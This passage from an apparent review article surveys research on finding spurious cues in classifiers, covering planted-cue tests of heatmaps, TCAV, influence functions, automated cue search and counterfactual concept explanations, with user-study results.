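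HANS provided a separate check when Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the models to rely less on the confirmed cues. Their most successful method for BERT used a small model whose only input was which rules were true, and gave less weight in BERT's training to examples that the small model predicted confidently. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, with little loss on MultiNLI. Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so BERT had barely exceeded that before. On pairs where the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise but did not follow from it, BERT improved only from 1.4% to 19.3%. RoBERTa started at 74.48% on HANS as a whole and gained 4.08 points.

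### Sentiment, toxic comments and preferred answers

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to two collections of film reviews. It found ten rules for each, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty rules had enough examples for the final test, but UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average changes were only −0.26 and −0.67 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words like "excellent" are the proper evidence for whether a review is favourable. BERT may still use such words. An edit that removes "terrible" while keeping the review negative has to leave or add other negative language, so a model that uses sentiment words properly should give much the same answer. The result also shows that rewriting a text doesn't always lower the model's probability, which makes the NLI results somewhat more convincing.

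CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. UNMASK found ten rules associated with toxic comments, six of which contained words for religious, racial or other identities. Removing the religious words, along with any other cues present, lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 points. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to group the comments for Deep Feature Reweighting, the last-layer retraining that also helped with the tissue images. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with human-supplied identity labels, so the automatic rules were an adequate substitute here.

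The largest change, −67 points, came from a rule for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic, but a mention of Muslims or black people is not. UNMASK confirmed both kinds of rule because its final test measures whether the model uses a cue, not whether the cue is legitimate.

The last application was to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing *reward models*, which score the answers of language models. In one part, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In the safety part, answers that refused a request for personal information were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 161), though a refusal may simply be the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on these cues, so the findings don't show whether reward models rely on them.

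### Why "Chicago" points to a fake review

Most people can see why a negation word might suggest a contradiction, but other words that influence classifiers make no sense to them. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) studied classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their data contained 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones by crowd workers who had imagined a stay. A simple classifier associated "Chicago", among other words, with fake reviews. It was 86.3% accurate, while people reached about 60% even after a tutorial.

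Lai and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. They also distinguish tasks where people set the standard, such as recognising objects, from tasks like this one, where a model may find patterns that people don't know. In the second kind of task, an odd cue isn't necessarily a fault.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, tried to turn such words into patterns that people can understand. They trained a simple word-based classifier ten times on different parts of the same reviews and kept the 30 words that were strong predictors every time. They then asked four language models what writing habits might explain these words. The answers were combined into nine proposed patterns. One was that fake reviews use prominent place or brand names. Another was that genuine reviews mention checkable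 details of the room, which would explain "bathroom" and "floor".

A language model can easily invent a convincing reason, so Qu and colleagues tested the patterns. They asked the four language models to classify the reviews with and without the patterns in the prompt. The patterns raised each model's accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, improved from 66.9% to 69.6%. Patterns that Haiku had suggested without seeing the 30 words lowered its accuracy to 59.9%, and patterns based on 60 sample reviews lowered it to 62.7%. The test can therefore expose unhelpful patterns, but because all nine were tested together, it can't show that the one about place names is correct.

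Qu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, where "Chicago" should be of little use. They gave each review a score for each pattern by asking how probable a language model would find the review after an instruction to write one with that pattern:

P(r | p) = Πᵢ P(wᵢ | p, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the pattern and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of review r. A classifier that used only individual words was 74.0% accurate on the other cities. One that used only the pattern scores was 71.7% accurate, though it caught more of the fake reviews, and one that used both was 77.9% accurate. The scores evidently add useful information, but some of it may not be about the patterns. For example, every additional word lowers the product, so the score also depends on the length of the review.

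Even a correct pattern explains the data better than it explains the classifier. The original classifier only weighs individual words and has no category for brands or place names. Saying that "Chicago" pushed a review towards "fake" is faithful to how it works. The pattern adds a possible reason why the word was useful in the training data. Qu and colleagues state that they treat the patterns as hypotheses, not as faithful accounts of the model.

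Qu and colleagues then showed eight people four genuine and four fake reviews with the classifier's predictions. When only the influential words were highlighted, all eight were confused. One said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". Some ignored the highlights, and others made up their own reasons, which differed from person to person. When each word came with a pattern, all eight began to think about writing habits instead of single words. In an earlier online study with 220 people, those who had seen the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the words.

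Most of the eight participants accepted the patterns that matched their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected the others. Qu and colleagues regard this as healthy, selective trust. But people are poor at spotting fake reviews without help, so the patterns that contradict their intuition may be the ones they most need to learn.

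## Planted cues that explanations and their readers missed

The people who read explanations of fake hotel reviews mostly accepted the ones that agreed with what they already thought. That leaves open whether an explanation would alert anyone to a cue they did not expect. Researchers can study this by planting a cue in the training data and confirming that the model uses it. They then know what the explanations should highlight, and can check whether they do and whether readers notice. Two studies led by Julius Adebayo of MIT took this approach and provide the strongest evidence against relying on explanations to find shortcuts.

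### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was still 97% accurate when shown only the sky or bamboo. The background was therefore enough for its decisions, although this doesn't show how much the network used the animals when they were present.

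The researchers explained the network with 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and versions of LRP. Another was *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It gives pixel i of image x the score:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The method works like expected gradients, which produced the heatmaps of the COVID-19 detectors, but it uses one fixed baseline x′ instead of many training images. The baseline stands for the absence of information and is usually a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the black image turns into the photograph. The integral averages the slope of the network's output F along the way, and the first factor, the pixel's difference from the baseline, scales this average.

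The slope at the photograph itself can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, so a plain gradient attributes none of the increase to the input. On the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives 1, the whole increase in output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′).

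As with LRP, scores can add up to the correct total and still divide the credit in different ways. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the game-theory method behind SHAP gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients also always gives a black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline, even if the network relies on that pixel.

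Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by its mathematical properties because they could not think of an experiment to distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a bad model. Planting a cue avoids much of this problem, since the experimenters know what the model has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, which square the slopes or take their variance, scored below 0.08. The researchers then tried a second ideal map, weighted by the importance that the same method gave to the background without the animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This second comparison is less demanding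 because it partly checks a method against itself, but most of the heatmaps did highlight the background.

The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training photographs, then compared heatmaps for the same photograph from a network trained with the wrong label and one trained with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a reader could hardly tell from a heatmap which photographs had wrong labels. This makes sense, since a bird is in the same place whatever its label.

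Another test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, hardly changed as the upper layers were randomized. The same was true of several related methods, including some versions of LRP. These heatmaps can look convincing but give little information about what the upper layers contributed.

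### What 54 testers made of the heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The five classifiers recognised ten breeds of dog. One worked properly, and another was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The other three had more obvious problems: one was trained on random labels, one had its top layer reset, and one was tested on breeds that weren't in its training data.

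Participants saw photographs, the classifier's breed predictions and heatmaps. They rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a photograph) or integrated gradients. The table gives the average ratings.

| Heatmap | Sound classifier | Classifier trained with planted backgrounds |
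|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the classifier that worked as intended when they saw the first two kinds of heatmap, but with integrated gradients they rated the classifier that relied on backgrounds slightly higher. Most participants noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

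Participants rejected the three broken classifiers more firmly, and mostly cited the wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps as their reason. Checking predictions is less helpful for finding a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on backgrounds gets the breed right as long as the backgrounds stay the same. Participants could check the labels because they could recognise dogs, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might use heatmaps more in fields they don't know. The study had no group that saw predictions alone, so it can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to any of the ratings.

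### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In the first study, the cue filled the background and the researchers knew about it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading the explanations doesn't know about the cue. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class, which in the hand X-rays was children before puberty.

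To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers calculated a *spurious score*:

Spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the model's predicted class for image x, and j is the class that goes with the cue. The score is the share of cue-free images assigned to other classes that switch to j when the cue is added. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty". The score is 180/200 = 0.90. The researchers counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, as this one does, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

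The score is an intervention test, which gives the study a firm basis. But the two thresholds exclude every model that scores between them, and many real shortcuts are partial, like the one networks learned from Waterbirds. The study therefore tested explanations on models that relied unusually heavily on a shortcut, which should have made that reliance easier to detect.

Adebayo and colleagues then used three measures to compare explanations:

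- *Known-signal detection* compares a spurious model's heatmap for an image that contains the cue with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who happens to look at such images would see nothing unusual.
- *False alarm* compares the heatmaps of a normal and a spurious model for an image with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because readers would suspect both models. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

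The table gives the average similarities for the hand X-rays. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
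| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, ideal heatmap | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, as the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs also showed. Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag, but it is one of the methods whose heatmaps hardly changed with the loss of a network's upper layers, so it may respond to sharp lettering even when the model does not use it.

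The heatmaps mostly failed to indicate the blur, with similarities to the ideal of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. A blur changes the texture of a large area without adding an object that a heatmap could highlight. These figures deserve some caution, because another table in the paper's appendix seems to make the same comparison for blurred hand X-rays and gives values from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

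The cause-for-concern values are also harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that heatmaps of untagged X-rays would not reveal the tag. But by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the heatmaps of spurious and normal models looked rather different. Heatmaps from two separately trained normal models might differ just as much, and comparing them would have shown how much variation to expect. The conclusion is still plausible, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a hospital with only one model has no sound model to compare it with.

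### Concepts and training images

The 2022 study also tested two kinds of explanation besides heatmaps. One is *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It measures whether a class depends on a concept the user chooses. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The method records the network's activations in one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction v, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, represents "more striped".

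For each zebra photograph x, TCAV calculates how much the zebra score h would change if the activations f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.80. The size of each effect doesn't matter, so a class could have a high score for a concept that barely affects it. Even a random set of pictures produces a direction and a score. The method therefore repeats the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeps only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

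Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with heatmaps by planting a cue. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with written captions, which were always correct for some networks and often wrong for others. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the pictures, and TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. When 50 online workers judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

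In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with concepts that a radiologist had marked in the hand X-rays, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and with the planted cues themselves. When they tested for the cues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But the scores for wrists and finger joints did not differ detectably between normal and spurious models, so someone who tested only the concepts a doctor would think of would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

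The other kind of explanation was training-example ranking. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once for every example would take too long, so they estimated the effect of giving training example z slightly more weight:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

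L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example, and ∇L is the direction of parameter change that increases that error fastest. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters. Removing one of n training examples changes the test loss by roughly −I/n. If there are 1,000 training images and one has an influence I of −50, removing it would raise the loss on the test image by about 0.05, so the training image helped the model's prediction. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, these estimates closely matched the results of retraining the model.

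This method looked promising at first. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues looked at the 86 most influential training images for each of 50 pictures with planted backgrounds. On average, 91% of those training images also had planted backgrounds. The 2022 study confirmed that a tagged test image brings up tagged training images, but the user must first choose a tagged image.

The ranking can even make a bad model look better. One common check is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. If the tag appears only on X-rays of children before puberty, a model that relies on it will tend to rank other tagged X-rays first and so pass the check, because all of these belong to that class.

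### Two hundred people, half of them forewarned

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a larger version of their user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group that the dog classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in a control condition, only the predictions. As before, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the classifier. The table gives the median ratings.

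| Explanation | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Spurious classifier, not told | Spurious classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the methods led uninformed participants to reject the spurious classifier. Among participants who had been told what to look for, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. The warning alone did not help, as warned participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 4 and the sound one a 3.

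The explanations had some effect on the uninformed participants. Their median rating for the spurious classifier was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 means indecision, and people given the training images were equally undecided about the sound classifier. The heatmaps and TCAV scores made people less enthusiastic about a bad classifier, but the effect is too weak to rely on for keeping a faulty model out of a hospital. TCAV's advantage also needs confirmation from other researchers, since Been Kim, its lead developer, co-wrote both of Adebayo's studies.

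### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

These results seem to contradict earlier successes such as the wolf experiment. The main difference is that readers in the wolf experiment could easily see the snow, and one of the classifier's mistakes, a husky in snow, suggested that snow was the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects, if that person explains an image containing the cue and asks about the class associated with it. Someone who doesn't suspect the cue can meet these conditions only by luck.

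Finding a cue in a random sample takes more luck when the cue is rare. The source tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so a random sample of 20 would include at least one tagged horse 99% of the time. If a tag appeared on only 2% of the photographs, a sample of 20 would include one just 33% of the time. The reader would still have to notice the tag and realise that it mattered more to the model than the other highlighted areas.

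In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants saw explanations of a biased classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, then predicted its decisions. Three heatmap methods helped them predict significantly better than they did with no explanation. But none of the heatmap methods helped with ordinary ImageNet photographs that a classifier had got wrong.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found some benefits, but in many studies heatmaps made no difference or worsened people's performance. When people had to assess the model, heatmaps usually helped only if its prediction was wrong. This makes them less useful for finding shortcuts, because a model with a shortcut tends to be right on familiar data.

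*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* is more optimistic, concluding that explanations would expose a planted cue even to a developer who didn't know about it. In the experiment that added coughs to "happy" speech recordings, the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. The conclusion may well be true of a cough, which anyone would recognise after listening to the highlighted moment, but the researchers did not test the explanations on uninformed listeners. In their published example, a model trained without the added coughs also gave the cough some importance, so a listener might have suspected that model too.

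### Letting a program propose the cues

If people struggle to think of the right cue, a program could propose candidates and test them. ACE, an early attempt at this, cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts for TCAV, so nobody has to name a concept in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the cutting step on their planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

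Newer systems use language models, which can suggest cues that don't correspond to a patch of the image. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a system called SAIA around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. SAIA first examines the images a classifier scores highest and proposes what they have in common. It then creates or edits images to test each idea. For example, to test whether a suit detector gives higher scores in business settings, it can put the same suit in a different setting and compare the scores.

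SAIA checks its answer on new images. A separate language model describes pictures that should get high or low scores if the answer is right, and an image generator generates the pictures. If the classifier's scores don't match the predictions, SAIA starts another round. In one case, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector responded to educational settings, but pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, so it revised its answer. Most runs finished within two to four rounds.

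Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers with planted reliance on 18 types of cue, including colour, background and a person's apparent gender. SAIA did considerably better with the self-checking rounds than without them. It also found previously unreported dependencies in existing models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and YOLOv8, tested as a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks. The YOLOv8 finding is worth following up, because a car that is slower to detect people who cross elsewhere could be dangerous.

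Because the system searches for high-scoring images, it is more likely than a random sample to find images that contain the cue. That addresses part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues identified. But the researchers built each test classifier by combining an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if a chosen attribute was missing, so the planted reliances were not shortcuts learned in training. All the attributes could be described in words, which suits a system that proposes cues in words and tests them with an image generator. SAIA might not propose cues such as a slight blur or the traces of a particular scanner.

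UNMASK has the same limitation with text, and so does the method of Bolaños and colleagues with sound. Automated search considers more possible cues than one person would think of, but a negative result rules out only the cues that the system could propose.

### Irrelevant details that won support

Explanations can also make people trust a model they should reject. Correll, Havens and Nourani (July 2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. "Trust junk", a term they borrow from earlier work, is material that makes a model seem trustworthy without helping anyone assess it.

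Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. It used records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, but its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. This was 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

The researchers randomly assigned 83 online participants to three groups. All three groups saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw those statistics too, along with charts comparing the candidate's grades and other features with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

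All the added information was correct, but the researchers chose it to mislead. The charts covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so readers would not notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The researchers left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the rule.

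Each participant judged eight candidates and then answered questions about the model. The table's last column, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the share of the variation between participants that the conditions account for.

| Outcome | Most information | Less information | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two groups) | 14% |
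| Wrongly followed the model | 89.3% | 75.3% (other two groups) | 11% |
| Trust in the model | 25.3 | 16.8 (first group) | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two groups) | 15% |
| Fairness across race, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.9 (first group) | 8% |

These effects are sizeable for information that had no bearing on how the model decided. The fairness result is less clear than the others. The second group also gave an average fairness rating of 4.8, so the accuracy statistics alone may have raised it. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

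The experiment was small. The third group received several additions at once, so it can't show which of them persuaded people. Correll and colleagues also did not test a fair model or a useful explanation. The same charts might have raised trust in any model, and feature importance scores might have lowered trust in this one. The experiment does show that people can have more confidence in a model that deserves none after seeing a factually correct explanation of it.

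Participants with less information did not work out the rule either. In the first group, 12 of the 28 participants noticed a possible problem with race or gender, more than in the other groups, and 8 said important information was missing. But only 3 of the 83 participants, one in each group, partly identified what the model was using, and none identified it fully.

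## Explaining an image classifier's mistakes

Shortcuts are hard to notice when a model's answers are correct, but a wrong answer gives people a reason to look for the cause. *Explaining Image Misclassification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Examples* (Haffar, Jebreel and colleagues, 2021) looks for the cause using *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. PromptExp later cites this paper in support of explaining prompts. Attackers use adversarial examples to cause errors, but the same technique can help explain errors that a model makes without any attack.

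Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018) had already tried this with systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. They looked for the smallest change to the input features that would correct a set of misclassified cases. For a single case, the search has the form:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = y

Here f is the classifier, x is the misclassified input, y is the correct label and δ is the change. The features that need the largest changes are the most likely reasons for the error. For example, if a harmless connection sets off an alarm but a shorter one would not, its duration probably caused the false alarm.

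Other researchers have searched for errors in models whose inner workings the user can't see. In *Explaining misclassification and attacks in deep learning via random forests*, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer imitate such a model with a set of small decision trees and calculate which features contributed to its wrong decisions. *Generating Deep Learning Model-Specific Explanations at the End User's Side* (2022) describes a method for customers of a paid service, who train a substitute for the provider's model and compute adversarial examples from it. The method needs unlabelled data amounting to only 0.5% of the provider's training set.

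The smallest change that corrects a mistake is harder to interpret for a photograph, because a single pixel doesn't have a meaning the way a connection's duration does. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 50,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an image falls 5 points short of the correct class. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction adds 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 points. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, nobody would see the difference. The change corrects the mistake but doesn't show a person what in the picture caused it.

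### The smallest change in concepts

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a change in concepts instead of pixels. As in TCAV, each concept, such as stripes, snow or blur, has a direction in the network's activations. They started with 170 concepts, most of them with 100 pictures that showed the concept and 100 that didn't, and dropped two whose directions separated the pictures poorly.

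For a misclassified image x, the method then looks for a weight for each concept:

minimise over w: CE(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂, with w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max

The function b computes the network's activations for the image, and t is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into class probabilities. C contains the concept directions, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the example pictures. CE is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y, so it falls as that probability rises. The other two terms penalise large weights, and the first of them pushes most weights to zero.

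Suppose that adding 0.6 of "stripes" raises the probability of "zebra" from 0.20 to 0.70. CE falls by 1.25, and the penalties add only about 0.07 with the paper's settings (α = 0.1 and β = 0.01), so the change is worthwhile. If adding 0.5 of "grass" would then raise the probability only from 0.70 to 0.71, the search would leave grass out, because CE would fall by 0.014 while the penalties rose by about 0.05.

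The limits on w keep the change realistic by preventing the search from adding a concept that the image already contains or removing one that it lacks. A simpler version of the method without these limits suggested adding water to a dog photograph that already contained water.

In one of the paper's examples, a network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog, which has a blotched coat. Adding stripes or removing polka dots would have made "zebra" more likely. In another example, the researchers caused the error themselves by gradually turning photographs of green apples grey until a network no longer recognised them. The weight for "greenness" rose as the colour faded.

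Abid and colleagues also planted cues, training 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal, with one animal always shown alongside a particular object or setting, such as dogs in snow. For each network, they then explained the misclassification of 50 photographs that showed the animal without its cue. On average, their method placed the planted cue among the three highest-weighted concepts for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 73% for CoCoX, an earlier method, and 2% for concepts chosen at random. The table gives four of the 20 cases. The control network learned from the same kinds of animal without a planted cue.

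| Animal and cue | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | Mistakes with cue in top three | Same, control network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 76% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Dog, grass | 96% | 56% | 70% | 0% |
| Bird, water | 78% | 42% | 96% | 66% |
| Elephant, building | 82% | 72% | 100% | 0% |

The drop in accuracy confirms that the first network relied on snow. The elephant errors are harder to explain. The network's error rate rose only from 18% to 28% without a building, so it would probably have missed most of those elephants anyway. Yet the method's explanation for every mistake was the missing building. Adding a building would presumably help the network recognise an elephant it had missed for another reason, such as an odd pose, so a change that corrects an error does not necessarily reverse its cause. The ten-point difference is imprecise because each accuracy comes from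 50 photographs, but the same caution applies to any counterfactual explanation.

The result for birds should also be interpreted cautiously, because the method often named water for the control network too. In all of these tests, the method changed the network's activations, not the photographs. Testing whether adding the real object would correct the mistake requires an edited or new photograph.

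The list of concepts also limits what the method can find. Abid and colleagues repeated the test after deleting each planted cue from the list, and they think the remaining suggestions still hinted at it. That is true of the dogs on beds, for which the top five included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard". For the dogs in snow, the suggestions were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and few people would guess snow from those.

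### Skin photographs and X-rays from the side

The first medical application was to a network that classified 114 skin conditions with 20% accuracy. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate ones and only 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin. For 23 of them, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would have helped most to correct the mistake.

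For other images, the method suggested less blur, less hair or a closer view. A dermatologist found these explanations plausible, though that doesn't show they were faithful. The method sometimes also suggested irrelevant concepts such as "water" and "ashcan", which Abid and colleagues attribute to their textures resembling those of skin. They advise users to ignore such suggestions. Users can easily recognize "ashcan" as irrelevant, but they might also ignore a strange cue that the network does use.

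The second application was a detector of collapsed lungs, trained on X-rays taken from the front or back at one US hospital. Its AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.779 on X-rays from another hospital, where some were taken from the side. The researchers picked 150 side views that the detector had misclassified. In all 150, removing the concept "lateral view" would have helped most.

This closely matches what the researchers knew about the training data, but they chose only images that had the suspected problem and that the detector got wrong. They didn't report whether the method also gives "lateral view" a large negative weight on side views that the detector classifies correctly. If it did, the concept would describe an unfamiliar kind of image more than the reason for a particular error. The detector also may not have learned a shortcut. It wasn't trained on side views of the chest, and may have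 been unable to interpret them.

### What a group of errors has in common

When a classifier labels a photograph of an ant as a bee, the photograph may also contain a flower, a leaf and a blurred background, any of which might have contributed to the mistake. Suppose 20% of all ant photographs contain flowers. One misclassified photograph containing a flower would then be unremarkable, but if 15 of 20 misclassified photographs contained flowers, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be less than one in a million.

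Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, look for such patterns automatically. Their method, Bias-to-Text, uses a captioning model to describe the misclassified images of a class and extracts the words that recur in the captions. It then scores each keyword a:

score(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct)

D_wrong and D_correct are the images of the class that the classifier got wrong and right. For each set, sim is the images' average similarity to the keyword, measured by CLIP, which matches images with captions. The subtraction filters out words that describe the whole class. For waterbirds, "bird" scored −0.09 because it fits the correctly classified images just as well as the misclassified ones, while "bamboo" scored 2.85.

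The reported correlation between these scores and a measure of accuracy on images that resemble the keyword is −0.95. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because both measures compare the same CLIP similarities between the same right and wrong answers.

Retraining provides better evidence. Kim, Mo and colleagues used the keywords to sort training images into the groups that Group DRO needs, then retrained classifiers with that method. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about as high as with the correct background labels (89.9%). The researchers also used CLIP itself as the classifier, comparing each photograph with short descriptions. Adding high-scoring keywords to the descriptions raised accuracy on the worst combination from 50.3% to 61.7%, while adding keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%.

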